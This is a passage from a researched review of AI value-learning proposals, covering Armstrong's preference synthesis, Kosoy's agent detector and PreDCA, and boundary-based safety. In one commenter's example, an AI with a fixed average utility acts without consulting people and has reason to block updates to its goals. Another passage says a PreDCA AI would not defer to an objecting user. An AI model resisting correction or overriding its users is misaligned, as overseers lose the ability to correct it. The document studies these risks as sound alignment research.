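where the gap is the difference between the utilities of the two outcomes. The weight appears twice because it sets both the length of the spring and its stiffness. Armstrong's justification is that people who only slightly prefer one thing to another usually don't much mind which they get.

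For rubes, put the floor at 0, the rube bin at x and the blegg bin at −x. The total to minimise is

20(20 − 2x)² + 2 × 12(12 − x)²,

and setting its derivative to zero gives x = (20² + 12²)/(2 × 20 + 12) ≈ 10.46. This lies between the 10 that the first preference asks for and the 12 that the other two ask for. The same calculation for bleggs gives 8.60.

The robot also has two meta-preferences. One, with weight 1, is that it should treat rubes and bleggs symmetrically. This lowers each rube weight by 1 and raises each blegg weight by 1, which closes most of the gap between them. The other, with weight 2, is that only preferences about bins should matter. This eliminates the preferences about the belt, which have weights of only 2 and 1. The robot may also have a view about the synthesis. Its answers vary slightly with the phrasing of a question, and it may hold that preferences with more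 variable answers should count for less.

| Stage | Reward for a rube in the right bin | Reward for a blegg in the right bin |
|---|---|---|
| First synthesis | 10.46 | 8.60 |
| After the two meta-preferences | 9.84 | 9.22 |
| After also reducing the weight of variable answers | 9.00 | 8.40 |

The last row is not quite the final result, because the weight of the robot's view about the synthesis must be balanced against a default weight for the standard method. The designers must choose that default, since nothing about the robot determines it.

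The first robot shows an identity preference when a second robot joins it. Asked in advance, it says it does not care which of them does the sorting, but during the work it turns out to want at least as much success as the other robot. Armstrong represents this as a smoothed minimum of 2U and U + U′, where U is the robot's own success and U′ is the other's. While U is smaller than U′, the first term is lower, and only the robot's own success raises it. Once U has caught up, success by either robot counts equally. The synthesis can correct the robot's mistaken earlier answer if the robot has a meta-preference for relying on later, better-informed answers.

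When purple cubes arrive, the synthesis could ignore them, treat them as partial rubes for a reduced reward, or use the two spare bins for intermediate objects. The robot's preferences do not determine the choice, which depends on how machine learning happens to extrapolate, on the designers' defaults or on further meta-preferences. A purple icosahedron is harder to classify. This robot associates rubes first with colour and then with sharp edges, so it groups the icosahedron with the rubes, but a robot with different associations might do the opposite.

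At the end, strange living and glowing things come down the belt, and the robot can press a button to stop them. A robot with only the bin preferences has no reason to press it, since it can ignore these objects. A cautious robot that still has the belt preferences may press it, because losing a rube off the end of the belt lowers its utility by 4.44, losing a blegg lowers it by 2, and it cannot tell what the new objects count as. For an object that is half rube and half blegg, Armstrong's formula makes pressing the button worth up to 3.22. But the robot's own wish to consider only bins, which looked like tidying up, had already removed the belt preferences and with them its only reason for caution.

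Armstrong acknowledges several weak points. He invented the robot because he could find no existing machine learning agent that was both contradictory and transparent enough. He assumes that its symbols are already grounded. He adds small, unimportant differences by hand and declares that machine learning would classify them as unimportant, and he says this part most needs a real system. He also ended up suspecting that there was a cleaner way to combine partial preferences.

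### What the route takes for granted

This approach first requires access to people's mental models. Armstrong hopes for much better brain scanners, and in the meantime would use psychology and people's own statements in situations where they are likely to be truthful. One reader replied that reading brains in such detail might require dangerous technology, which the AI would need before it had learned what people value. Relying on statements is also a problem because, as a commenter on the toy model noted, people are bad at using a consistent scale across several orders of magnitude and don't know it. The commenter concluded that a good model of a person should also learn from other kinds of evidence.

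Someone must also decide which inner comparisons count. People who are afraid of flying often wish they weren't, and Armstrong would let that wish reduce the weight given to the fear. Fear of amusement park rides is less simple, because riders do not want to be paralysed by it but would be disappointed to feel perfectly safe.

The method also assumes that the designers' arbitrary choices do little harm, which the toy model gives some reason to doubt. The robot has no preference between a blegg on the floor and one on the belt, so nothing fixes the level of the belt outcomes relative to the others. Armstrong's rule sets the average of the belt outcomes to zero. The four squares of the belt and the exit then have utilities of 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2, where he says common sense would give 0, −1, −2, −3 and −4. The discussion of *Categorial preferences and utility functions* notes a weakness in this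 kind of averaging, that adding near-copies of one outcome shifts the whole group. Suppose the robot distinguishes ten places where a lost blegg may land and hardly cares which it is. The average falls, the rule raises every outcome to compensate, and the penalty for losing a blegg shrinks from 2 to about 0.7, even though the robot cares about bleggs as much as before.

Armstrong defends the synthesis by arguing that it only has to be adequate. The future may contain the resources of billions of galaxies, and most preferences have diminishing returns, so at some point satisfying a neglected preference takes almost nothing away from the others. Different starting choices would then lead to different but acceptable futures. This argument works for preferences that resources can satisfy, but it is weaker for someone who wants something not to happen anywhere, and it doesn't help with a preference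 that the process has left out. Armstrong's greatest fear was that he would keep adding patches until he could think of no more, and then wrongly conclude that the method was safe.

Finally, the agenda begins with "a human H" at a given time, but contains no method for finding H in a description of the physical world or for deciding where H stops. A program that starts from atoms would have trouble recognising a human, though Armstrong can reasonably say that people rarely have trouble recognising one another.

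### Extending a preference nobody can define

One reader of the agenda had a partial preference that positive conscious experiences exist. To extend it to all possible worlds, a program would have to decide whether an arbitrary physical system contains a mind having such an experience. Philosophers cannot do this, and the reader did not see how standard machine learning could. He proposed finding out what people do when they "do philosophy" and teaching that to an AI.

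Armstrong conceded that standard machine learning was not yet up to the task. He thought the problem belonged to symbol grounding and webs of connotation rather than to the later stage of generalisation. Moving it there does not make it easier, because a web of connotations works when concepts vary together as they do in normal human experience, and an arbitrary physical system is about as far from that experience as possible.

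The same difficulty arises with a philosopher who, on reflection, wants to settle his values by argument. To respect that wish, an AI would apparently have to learn to do philosophy well. Armstrong expected his method to produce something more modest. He thought the philosopher would see why someone had built it, but would find it ad hoc in places and less coherent than he would like. Armstrong considers that adequate, but it is much less clear whether it is good enough for questions such as which beings are conscious, where a mistake could affect very many of them.

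### Whether a utility function is the right kind of object

Some things that people want from an AI are awkward to express as a score for states of the world. Suppose designers want a robot that accepts correction, and they have a detector that rates how well a decision process accepts it. To build this into a utility function, as one reader explained, they must work out which decision process a given state of the world contains, then convert the rating into utility. The robot must then predict which states its possible decision processes would lead to. A robot with superhuman foresight might follow all of these dependencies, but for any other robot, each conversion is another opportunity for error.

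The reader accepted that some formal synthesis is necessary and that it might end in a utility function. He also suspected that going through states of the world may keep a goal stable as an AI becomes more intelligent. Armstrong's function already scored histories as well as present states, so it can represent preferences about how things happen, such as "don't speak ill of the dead" or the wish to win by a clever move, but it still requires the conversions.

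Another problem, according to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, is that utility functions neglect the possibility that some values are incommensurable. Someone may find neither a career in music nor one in medicine better, yet not regard them as equally good, since a small rise in a doctor's salary would not make medicine the better choice. A utility function has to rank one career above the other or give them equal value. A smooth minimum changes how much of one good compensates for another, but it still gives every option a number. The agenda uses defaults so that the process always reaches an answer, and an AI does have to do something. In such cases, the answer records a decision about how to act and shouldn't be read as a fact about what the person prefers.

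Another reader went further than Armstrong, arguing that people are clusters of atoms and have preferences only relative to some simplified model of them. In his view, the utility function therefore exists in the AI's model of the person, and once designers have chosen a model and a procedure, there are no "actual preferences" to check the result against. Armstrong answered that this was one reason he spoke of synthesising the function rather than learning it. When the reader worried about how this would sound to the public, Armstrong suggested saying that people have no *consistent* preferences and that the AI looks for a good approximation to the ones they have.

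The two descriptions differ, because an approximation needs something to approximate. Armstrong's partial answer is the comparisons people make in their heads, which an AI could get wrong. But nothing in a person's head corresponds to the completed function. If an AI collects these comparisons correctly but combines them wrongly, the only evidence will be that somebody finds the result unacceptable, so a great deal depends on the final checks.

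### Steiner's case against hand-made parts

Charlie Steiner, in *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, liked the outline better than most proposals for value learning. His main criticism is that the agenda looks to him like a list of hand-designed features. Image recognition researchers spent years designing features by hand, but they eventually succeeded with far larger models that used far more computing power and almost no hand-designed features. He adds that engineers learn how water, steel and concrete behave before they design a dam, and that nobody yet knows the equivalent facts about value learning.

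Steiner places human values at a level of description above biology and below population statistics. Because training for prediction pushes a model towards the lower levels, Steiner does not conclude that a large model trained to predict people would be enough. With present medicine, an AI would do the same things for somebody who wants to stay healthy whether it had learned the concept "healthy" or a detailed description of their organs. If technology one day made it possible to become a cyborg, the person might accept gladly, but an AI that had learned the description of the organs would refuse on their behalf.

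A commenter replied that people with differently organised brains learn one another's values, and that any generally capable AI will have to generalise well anyway. Where several generalisations fit the data, the system could ask people about the cases where those generalisations differ. Steiner answered that "generalising well" covers different tasks. A program that has learned to turn handwritten numbers from 0 to 20 into binary may work perfectly on those numbers and still fail on 33. Matching human answers in new situations would not be enough either, because people answer badly when a case is unfamiliar.

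Armstrong responded similarly when someone raised the image recognition point about his condensed agenda. He was willing to believe that the methods that recognise cats might learn a human theory of mind from suitable data, but said this would leave underdefined preferences undefined. So he and Steiner both think that people must supply information about which generalisation they want, though Steiner doubts that it should take the form of a sequence of hand-designed stages.

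Steiner's criticism of meta-preferences is more serious. People often give advice about how to reason about values that would be disastrous if a machine followed it. Armstrong's scheme collects these remarks one at a time, without an overall model of the person to keep them consistent. Steiner compares this to consulting a series of amnesiacs. The robot that cared only about bins is a small example. With a model of the whole robot, we might have seen that its belt preferences also protected it against strange objects. Armstrong's rule that weak meta-preferences should not override strong preferences would not have saved the belt preferences, because they were weak too.

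### Armstrong's later work

Armstrong continued working on the synthesis for a time. He illustrated it with *Star Wars* in January 2020 and proposed another possible preference algorithm in April 2021. In the 2022 podcast interview, he discussed how goals fail when a world model changes. This is a more general form of the purple cubes problem, and it concerns the defect of human values that he had called the hardest. Solving it would repair the agenda's weakest stage and would be equally useful to researchers who do not intend to synthesise anyone's preferences.

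## Second position: find agents and their utility functions in one step

Armstrong's agenda starts with a person someone has already picked out, but the program imagined in the 2019 comment has to find people by itself. It also needs a criterion for rejecting the utility functions under which every stone counts as a perfect agent. A few researchers have tried to write that criterion as a formula. Nobody can yet apply their formulas to a real person, but they show what the one-step approach has to assume.

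### Bayes' theorem in a world of cells

The idea predates the comment. In *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, Oesterheld (2015) set out to define preference utilitarianism precisely. This is the ethical theory that an outcome is better the more it satisfies everyone's preferences. Earlier formal versions had worked well in economics, but they treated agents as basic ingredients of the world, separate from the matter around them. Oesterheld models the world as a cellular automaton, a grid in which each cell repeatedly updates its state according to a fixed rule and its neighbours' states. An agent in this world is a pattern of cells, made of the same material as everything else.

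To get from a pattern s to a utility function u, Oesterheld uses Bayes' theorem:

P(u | s) = P(s | u) · P(u) / P(s).

Here P(u) is the plausibility of u before anyone looks at the pattern, and P(s | u) is the probability of finding such a pattern if u were its utility function. This gives a probability for every possible utility function without anyone having to list the pattern's preferences. Someone who gives one function a probability of 0.7 and another 0.3 can score any future of the grid by adding 0.7 times its value under the first to 0.3 times its value under the second.

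Oesterheld does not claim that this is ready to use. P(s | u) is the difficult factor. If that factor is high whenever s does what u rewards, then the utility function that rewards exactly what s does will get the highest possible value, and only a low P(u) can prevent that function from being chosen.

### A measure of how well a policy serves a goal

Vanessa Kosoy, who came to alignment research from software engineering, has taken this position furthest. Kosoy and Appel, in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, measure an agent's intelligence by comparing its policy with policies drawn at random. In simplified form, the measure is

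g(π | U) = −log₂ Pr[U(π′) ≥ U(π)],

where π is the agent's policy, π′ is a random policy and U gives the utility that a policy achieves. If half of all random policies do at least as well as π, then g is 1 bit. If about one in a thousand does, g is 10 bits.

This suggests a way to infer what an agent wants. A utility function is a good candidate if the agent is unusually good at satisfying it and if it has a short description. With K(U) for the length in bits of the shortest description of U, as before, the rule is

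P(U) ∝ 2^(g(π | U) − K(U)).

An extra bit of g doubles the probability of U, and an extra bit of description halves it.

One example is a thermostat that senses only whether a room is cold or hot, and can heat, idle or cool. A policy assigns one action to each reading, so there are 3 × 3 = 9 policies, which we can treat as equally likely. This thermostat heats when the room is cold and cools when it is hot.

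Suppose first that the thermostat's goal is to stay near 20 degrees. It gains a point when it pushes the temperature towards 20, loses one when it pushes the temperature away, and gets nothing for idling. The thermostat scores 2, and none of the other eight policies scores as high, so g = log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits.

Now suppose that the thermostat's goal is to be warm, so that heating always gains a point and cooling always loses one. One policy heats on both readings and scores 2, two policies heat on one reading and idle on the other and score 1, and three policies, including the thermostat's own, score 0. Six of the nine policies therefore do at least as well as the thermostat's, and g = log₂(9/6) = 0.58 bits.

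The lengths of the descriptions depend on the language, so we have to stipulate them. If "stay near 20 degrees" takes 3 bits and "be warm" takes 2, their weights are 2^0.17 = 1.125 and 2^(−1.42) = 0.375. The odds are 3 to 1 that the thermostat wants to stay near 20 degrees, although "be warm" is simpler. The same calculation works for other goals:

| Goal | Description (bits) | Policies that do at least as well | g (bits) | Weight |
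|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay near 20 degrees | 3 | 1 of 9 | 3.17 | 1.125 |
| Do what this device does | 3.17 | 1 of 9 | 3.17 | 1 |
| Nothing | 1 | 9 of 9 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Be warm | 2 | 6 of 9 | 0.58 | 0.375 |
| Stay away from 20 degrees | 4 | 9 of 9 | 0 | 0.0625 |

The last row is encouraging because the formula separates a goal from its opposite, which a preference for simplicity alone could not do. The opposite goal loses by 18 to 1 because the thermostat is as bad as possible at staying away from 20 degrees. A stone that can do only one thing has a g of 0 for every goal, so the formula gives no reason to call it an agent.

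### Goals that only describe behaviour

The second row is a problem because its utility function, "Do what this device does", nearly ties with the sensible answer. This is the same utility function that made the stone a perfect agent. It takes 3.17 bits, the number needed to pick one policy out of nine. In a language that shortened it to 3 bits, the tie would be exact.

A more complicated thermostat gives the same result. With 20 possible temperature readings, there are about 3.5 billion policies, and both goals have a g of 31.7 bits. But the rule "heat below 20, cool above" is still about as short as the goal "stay near 20 degrees".

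A reader of a summary of Kosoy's idea pointed out that, if we treat all policies as equally likely, a function that rewards exactly what a person does beats the person's ordinary goals once there are enough choices. Nobody pursues an ordinary goal perfectly, so a person's g for that goal falls further behind the maximum with every choice they make. The function that rewards their exact behavior always has the maximum g, and its only penalty is for describing their brain, a description whose length is fixed.

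Kosoy and Appel suggest drawing the random policies from a simplicity prior, which makes policies with short descriptions more likely. A policy π whose shortest description has K(π) bits is then drawn with probability roughly 2^(−K(π)) or more. Since π always does as well as itself, g cannot be much larger than K(π), whatever the goal. The rigged function has to contain a description of π, so K(U) is also about K(π), and g − K(U) is about 0. An ordinary goal can score higher if its description is much shorter than the policy's and few simple policies serve it equally well.

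Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, uses this argument against Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion that behaviour alone is not enough to infer a utility function. She interprets the score as the number of bits in a policy's description that contribute to its agency. The thermostat has almost none, because its rule and its goal are equally short. She would not expect a definite answer for a system like that, but she expects one for systems that are very good at getting what they want.

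This repair gives a chess grandmaster too little credit. A short program with unlimited time could play perfect chess by searching every possible game, so good chess is not very rare under a prior based only on program length. To be useful, the measure must take computing time into account. Kosoy says that hers inherits this and other faults from AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, and that she will have to replace its priors with more frugal ones. Finding them is an open problem in her programme.

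### Searching the universe for programs

Kosoy's plan for finding people in the physical world is PreDCA (Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance). It relies on infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory she developed with Appel. An infra-Bayesian agent can hold a set of probability distributions instead of just one, and it chooses the action with the best worst-case expected result across that set.

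The physicalist half concerns the agent's point of view. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy tells Filan about an AI whose hypotheses are about what its camera will show. If someone throws a towel over the camera, every pixel turns black. For this AI, "the laws of physics change whenever all the pixels are black" is hardly more complicated than ordinary physics, because the exception is easy to state in terms of pixels. A physicist would find the idea absurd. Kosoy's AI instead describes the universe without giving itself a special position, and then searches that universe for places where its own source code is running.

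The same search can find other programs, including any that a human brain runs. To decide whether the universe runs a program, the AI checks whether the world would look different if the program had a different output. Suppose a program's output is unknown, and a lamp will be lit with probability 0.9 if the output is 1 and 0.2 if it is 0. The two predictions overlap by 0.2 on the lamp being lit and by 0.1 on it being dark, for a total of 0.3. Kosoy and Appel prove a bound that makes this total the maximum probability that the universe does not run the program. If the lamp were equally likely to be lit in both cases, it would provide no evidence that the program was running.

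The test can show that a program is running, but it can never show that a program isn't running, because a closer look might reveal some physical detail that depends on the program's output.

Combining the test with the measure of agency gives what Kosoy calls an agent detector, a mathematical operation that takes a hypothesis about the universe and returns the agents in it. This is nearly the solution.py of the 2019 comment. It has an advantage over watching people because a program determines what someone would do even in situations they never meet. The detector should also settle where a person begins and ends. A person's inputs might be the light on the retina or the voltages at the surface of the brain, and an inner monologue might count as input, output or neither. PreDCA selects the program that scores highest as an agent from all those that could produce the same behaviour. Kosoy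 says she does not know what the answer would be for humans.

### From a list of agents to one user

Unlike solution.py, PreDCA includes a way to choose which of the listed agents the AI should serve. An agent is a precursor of the AI if it could have prevented the AI from existing by following a different policy. Precursors include the engineer who switched the AI on, a cat that could have bitten through the power cable, and distant aliens who could have invaded the Earth long ago.

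Kosoy found a technical flaw in this definition. If the engineer is certain to switch the AI on under some hypothesis, assuming that she leaves it off contradicts that hypothesis, and the theory has no clear way to handle the contradiction. Kosoy suggests also considering vaguer versions of the hypothesis that leave the engineer's choice open.

Classification then has to separate the engineer from the cat and the aliens. Kosoy proposes combining several tests, such as the measured level of intelligence and a rough model of humans based on neuroscience. In another test, the AI starts up in a room with its user, who can read everything it prints while it watches through a camera. The two affect each other almost immediately, and no other agent interacts with the AI so closely. The designers would have to make sure that nothing else in the room counts as an agent, a problem Kosoy compares to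 the film *The Fly*.

Classification is also a defense against manipulation. An AI that prefers simple hypotheses may suspect that it lives in a simulation run by a powerful being that hopes to influence it. Under that hypothesis the simulator is also a precursor, so the AI might adopt the simulator's goals. PreDCA therefore discards any hypothesis with a precursor that is definitely not a human, an animal or an earlier AI.

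Finally, the AI infers the user's utility function from the program that the user was running before the AI existed, and acts on it. Changing the user afterwards would not change that program, so the AI has no reason to manipulate people into wanting things that are easier to provide. This is an advantage over designs in which a person keeps reporting their preferences to a machine that can influence the reports. However, the AI also acts on what the user wanted at one moment, so any later change of mind matters only as far as the earlier self would have wanted it to.

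Kosoy acknowledges a tension in this last stage. She expects the inference to become exact only as the user's competence grows without limit, but a perfectly competent user would not need help. For an ordinary person, errors in the inferred goals may cancel out whatever the AI gains by pursuing them better. She hopes to show that an AI with faster hardware can still improve on the user's results.

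### A version for systems that plan with a world model

PreDCA requires an AI with infra-Bayesian foundations, which nobody has built. *Finding Goals in the World Model*, written during a 2022 training programme for alignment researchers, adapts PreDCA's main ideas to a more familiar design. It assumes a much stronger successor to EfficientZero, a game-playing system that learns a model of its environment and searches for good actions within that model. It excludes systems that acquire their goals through end-to-end training, so it does not apply directly to large language models.

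The developers train the world model only to predict observations. Meanwhile, a program called the Agentometer searches the model for agents, and an operator recognition program identifies which of them is the operator, the person in charge. Together, the two programs produce a probability distribution over the policies the operator may be following. The Utiliscope converts this into a distribution over the operator's possible utility functions, using g and a simplicity prior as in the thermostat example. Once this estimate is good enough, the planner maximises the estimated utility.

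The researchers implemented a small example of their proposal, with a few possible utility functions, policies and environments, and an agent whose boundary they fixed in advance. The example tests the arithmetic but not whether anyone could find an agent in a trained network, which a defender of the proposal called the difficult part. He did not know whether to search through parts of the network or through pairs of regions in its activation space, and he thought either search would be impractical without good shortcuts.

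One commenter noticed a danger in giving the planner a distribution. Suppose the AI is considering putting everyone into a permanent state of artificial bliss. It estimates a 60 per cent chance that people want this, in which case doing it is worth 100, and a 40 per cent chance that they do not, in which case it is worth −100. Leaving them alone is worth 0. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20. Asking first and doing what people say has an expected value of 0.6 × 100 = 60, so the AI should ask.

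But suppose the designers have replaced the distribution with a single, fixed average function. Bliss is now worth 20 whatever people say, and leaving them alone is still worth 0. Asking first is worth only 0.6 × 20 = 12, because the AI would respect a refusal and get 0 instead of 20. This AI acts without asking, and it has a reason to stop anyone from updating the function. The planner therefore needs to know both the distribution and which future evidence would change it.

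### If a program can find agents, why not read their preferences directly?

Another commenter on the proposal questioned whether the Utiliscope was necessary, arguing that all the "secret sauce" was in the Agentometer. If researchers understood neural networks well enough to build an Agentometer, they could look at what becomes active when the AI thinks about its operator, find the bundle of preferences there and point to it. To the commenter, this seemed easier than recovering a complete policy and then running it through a formula.

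The defender agreed that identifying the operator would work roughly like this. He said that g was meant to reduce how much anyone had to understand about the network, because it measures only how well a computation achieves goals, regardless of how it is organised. The part that extracts candidate policies can therefore be crude. It can return fragments of agents and things that are not agents at all, and g will pick out the candidates that behave most like agents. He also expected g to keep working if a very capable AI represented people in a way no human would recognise.

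The commenter had already replied to this last point in the question. If the AI stops representing the operator as an agent, the Agentometer may find nothing to pass on. So whether g is useful depends on what the world model contains. Reading off the operator's goals is simpler if the model represents them separately, as people do when they think about one another. But if it represents the operator as a mass of interacting neurons, there are no separate goals to read off, and they can only be calculated from the policy. That calculation compares the operator's policy with alternatives, so someone must be able to replace the policy in the model with another, which also takes a good deal of understanding.

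The exchange also shows that the two routes are more similar than they seem. A world model with a readable set of preferences for each person would give Armstrong what he needs for his first stage. The one-step approach is a distinct proposal only where no such set can be found.

### The assumption inside the measure

Someone else asked whether the proposal ignored Armstrong's theorem, since it infers the policy and the utility function together. The answer was that it uses a prior favouring more intelligent agents, which is close to the near-optimality assumption Shah and colleagues tested. The measure therefore gets around the theorem by adding the normative assumption that people are probably good at getting what they want.

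A habitual gambler who goes to the casino on nine evenings out of ten illustrates the assumption's effect. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to spend the ten evenings. Only 11 include at least nine casino visits, whereas 1,023 include at least one evening at home. If "gamble" and "stay at home" are equally simple and all 1,024 ways are equally likely, the formula gives odds of 93 to 1 that he wants to gamble. He may be desperate to stop, but the formula penalises that explanation because wanting to stop and failing looks like incompetence.

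*Finding Goals in the World Model* replies that irrational behaviour should show up as a lower g instead of as strange exceptions in the utility function. Suppose that a kind of mistake lowers g by five bits. Under the formula, it counts as a mistake if adding it to the person's goals takes more than five bits, and as something the person wants if it takes fewer. Scattered slips take many bits to describe, so they count as mistakes. A bias such as "always take the nearer reward" takes very few, and over a lifetime it may lower g by a great many bits. The method is therefore most likely to confuse biases with values where the biases are systematic, which is also where methods that assume noisy but rational behaviour fail.

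Under the proposal, designers could adjust the balance between simplicity and intelligence by testing it on simple agents, and let the bonus for intelligence fall again above some level, since people are not perfect. A designer can check the answer for artificial agents, but for the gambler, choosing the balance amounts to deciding how much of his behaviour to count as mistakes.

Kosoy can say more in his defence, because her detector has access to his whole policy, including what he would do if a friend offered to keep his wages or if he read about how casinos design their machines. She thinks irrationality comes mostly from limited computing power, limited information and noise, and her evidence is that people who learn about irrationality change their behaviour. Her measure also covers more than outward behaviour. She models a thinking agent as one that runs computations on an inner computer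 and observes the results, so its policy includes something like its conscious thoughts. Two gamblers who spend their evenings identically could therefore have different policies, just as the two versions of Alice called the same bet for opposite reasons.

That would help a good deal if the theory can interpret a brain in this way, but we would still need to decide how much each imaginary situation should count. Suppose one gambler would stop after a single conversation and another only after years of treatment. Both have policies that include stopping, and whether either of them "really" wants to stop depends on the prior over situations.

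Kosoy is not persuaded by the more general complaint that human beings don't have utility functions. She argues that asking whether an AI is safe or good already treats people as having more or less definite values, so a model that does the same is suited to the question. She compares this to speaking of the sun's centre of mass, which is useful in astronomy although no exact fact settles which particles belong to the sun. This is a reasonable defence of using an approximate model, but it does not show that the model with the most competent agent in it is the right one. Steiner wanted the AI to model people in the way they wish to be modelled, and g does not take those wishes into account.

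### Objections to PreDCA and Kosoy's replies

Critics of PreDCA have mostly looked for ways the AI could settle on the wrong user. One asked what would happen if a simulator altered reality slightly, so that signals between the user and the AI took longer and the user no longer passed the test. Kosoy replied that a simulation has to reproduce everything the AI can observe, including its responses to the user's responses, or the AI will reject the hypothesis. The critic answered that the AI cannot observe every detail of the user's brain, which leaves the simulator some freedom. Kosoy accepted this, but said a small delay would not take the user outside the threshold. She was more concerned about a simulation whose sketch of the user is too crude to register as an agent. The theory might then need a definition of a coarse-grained agent.

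She also has a conjecture that would make much of this filtering unnecessary. She expects two physicalist agents to reach similar beliefs if they inhabit the same universe, start with similar priors and share most of their evidence. An AI would then take a simulation seriously only if its user should too. The conjecture is informal, and it applies to the user only if humans reason like physicalist agents, which Kosoy considers unclear.

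Another objection was that, although PreDCA defends against hostile agents that appear inside a hypothesis, a practical AI would update its hypotheses using complicated shortcuts, and an unwanted goal could develop in those shortcuts. Kosoy answered that her AI would instead run an algorithm that is proven, or at least conjectured with good support, to converge on the correct hypothesis with high probability. This satisfied the critic, but the reply depends on whether such an algorithm can be found for a world as complicated as ours. Much of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* is about the search for one.

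The most damaging result for the one-step approach came from the comments on that agenda. Kosoy had conjectured that if a policy is ideal for two utility functions, the two must be essentially the same. A reader found a problem, and Kosoy agreed that the conjecture as stated was "obviously false". A second utility function can match the true one except that it makes everything worthless after some action the agent never takes. The agent still has no reason to take that action, so its policy is ideal for both functions. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* now includes a note about this, and Kosoy thinks other versions of the conjecture may be true.

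The counterexample matters for an AI that is supposed to help. Suppose a woman never moves abroad because she is happy where she is. Under one utility function, life abroad would be pleasant but slightly worse, and under another it would be worthless. Both explain everything she does. If her town floods and the AI has to decide whether to take her abroad, its decision depends on which function it uses. A simplicity prior may favour the one without the arbitrary exception, and her policy for floods would help distinguish them if the detector could find it. Even so, perfect behaviour does not by itself determine the utility function, and an AI more powerful than its user will often face choices that the user's behaviour does not cover.

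Kosoy also acknowledges that the definition of a precursor may have serious holes, and that building the classifier takes knowledge from outside computer science, for which she had no concrete plan. She also says that once the AI was confident it had found its user, it would defer to them only as far as the inferred utility function required. A user who objected to the result would then have no special authority over it, a danger that Armstrong's approach shares.

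### Where the programme stands

For several years the largest flaw in the theory was what Kosoy and Appel call the monotonicity principle. Their test can never show that a program is not running, so an agent built on it could never judge that running one more program made the world worse. A selfish agent of this kind had to regard its own death as the worst possible outcome and every extra copy of itself as an improvement. People can imagine a world so full of suffering that it would be better empty, but PreDCA could not have represented that judgement. Kosoy now reports a solution that seems satisfactory, and a post on a non-monotonic version of the theory followed in April 2025.

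She has also renamed infra-Bayesian physicalism to Formal Computational Realism, and PreDCA first to Physicalist Superimitation and then to Computational Superimitation. "Superimitation" means pursuing the same goals as someone else, but much more effectively.

The protocol was still an informal model in 2023. Kosoy planned to make it rigorous under unrealistic assumptions and then relax them step by step, but to give this work second priority until the general theory of agents was much further along. Her later work has followed that order. Kosoy has published on a form of learning in which a program may give several answers at once and is right if one of them is, and Appel is the first author of a paper on making decisions when each model allows a set of probability distributions. A paper on sequence prediction appeared in April 2026. These results concern how an agent can learn and act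 under uncertainty, which the plan has to cover before it turns to detecting agents. Kosoy says the programme has more open problems ready to work on than researchers to work on them.

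## Third position: protect or empower agents without a utility function

Some researchers would not use the utility function that Armstrong's synthesis and Kosoy's detector both produce. They want an AI either to protect the boundary between a person and the rest of the world, or to increase what the person can do.

### Critch's boundaries

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, began a series of posts on boundaries in 2022. A boundary, such as a cell membrane, a person's skin, a fence around a family's yard or a national border, roughly separates what happens on one side from what happens on the other. Critch wants "to treat boundaries as more fundamental than preferences", because he thinks they are a better basis for a good working relationship between humanity and AI (quoted in *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*). For instance, we can leave a bacterium's membrane intact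 without first deciding what the bacterium wants.

Critch defines a boundary as a directed Markov blanket. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that screens off the inside of a system from the outside, so that anyone who knows the state of the blanket learns nothing more about the inside by looking at the outside. Critch's version is directed because it separates incoming influences from outgoing ones. It divides the world at time t into four parts:

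- Vₜ, the viscera, is the inside, such as a person's thoughts or a cell's chemistry.
- Pₜ, the passive boundary, is where the surroundings act on the system, as they do through the senses.
- Aₜ, the active boundary, is where the system acts on its surroundings.
- Eₜ, the environment, is everything else.

If the boundary is perfect, the environment affects the viscera only through P, and the viscera affect the environment only through A. Real boundaries leak, and mutual information measures how much. I(X; Y | Z) is the number of bits that X reveals about Y to someone who already knows Z. For a single time step, the two leaks are

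infiltration = I(Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁ ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ)

exfiltration = I(Pₜ₊₁, Eₜ₊₁ ; Vₜ | Aₜ, Pₜ, Eₜ).

Suppose Ann watches a coin land. The result reaches her memory through her eyes, so once we know what her eyes registered, knowing the result teaches us nothing more about her memory, and infiltration is zero. If an implant instead writes the result straight into her memory, infiltration is 1 bit. If a scanner reads from her brain which of eight numbers she is thinking of, without her taking any action, exfiltration is 3 bits.

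A lie reaches Ann through her ears, so it causes no infiltration, even if it harms her. Low infiltration is therefore not enough to keep a person safe.

### A minimum for safety

David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, gives boundaries a limited role in a larger plan, which the British government funded with about £50 million over three years. People would build a model of the world with the help of AI and keep the most capable systems isolated. They would accept a plan only if it is for a limited task and verifiably meets certain safety criteria, one of which is that it does not violate anyone's boundaries. This is far less ambitious than teaching an AI human values, but he hopes that a list of criteria simple enough for people to understand will make a catastrophe very unlikely.

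In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, he agrees that protecting boundaries would cover much of safety but not all of it. Designers would have to specify clean air, clean water and a few other needs separately. A commenter on *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* gave him several cases that show why. In his sense of the term, someone who destroys all your food without touching you has almost certainly not pierced your boundary, and someone who withholds a cure for your fatal disease definitely has not.

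These additions are so basic that designers can choose them without knowing any individual's preferences, but a short list leaves gaps. Another commenter imagined an AI that automates the whole economy, waits until people have forgotten how to run it and then stops maintaining it. Everyone dies, although the AI has not interfered with anybody. One answer was that if the AI had promised to support people, breaking that promise would be stealing from them, but this extends the idea of a boundary to cover agreements.

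davidad's own test for piercing compares two models. One is a simplified model in which a person exchanges information and influence with the world only in the usual ways. The other also allows influences to cross the boundary anywhere. An action pierces the boundary if it makes the first model predict worse relative to the second. Encasing someone's house in concrete while they are inside probably counts, because people can normally walk to nearby streets. Pouring more concrete around someone who is already trapped does not count, because it changes nothing further.

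Ordinary speech does not pierce a boundary on this test. Advertising is harder to classify, and davidad calls it a weak point of the concept, since a model of normal life already includes a good deal of manipulation. He suggests adding rules, such as forbidding autonomous superhuman systems to communicate with people.

### The virus and the nutrient

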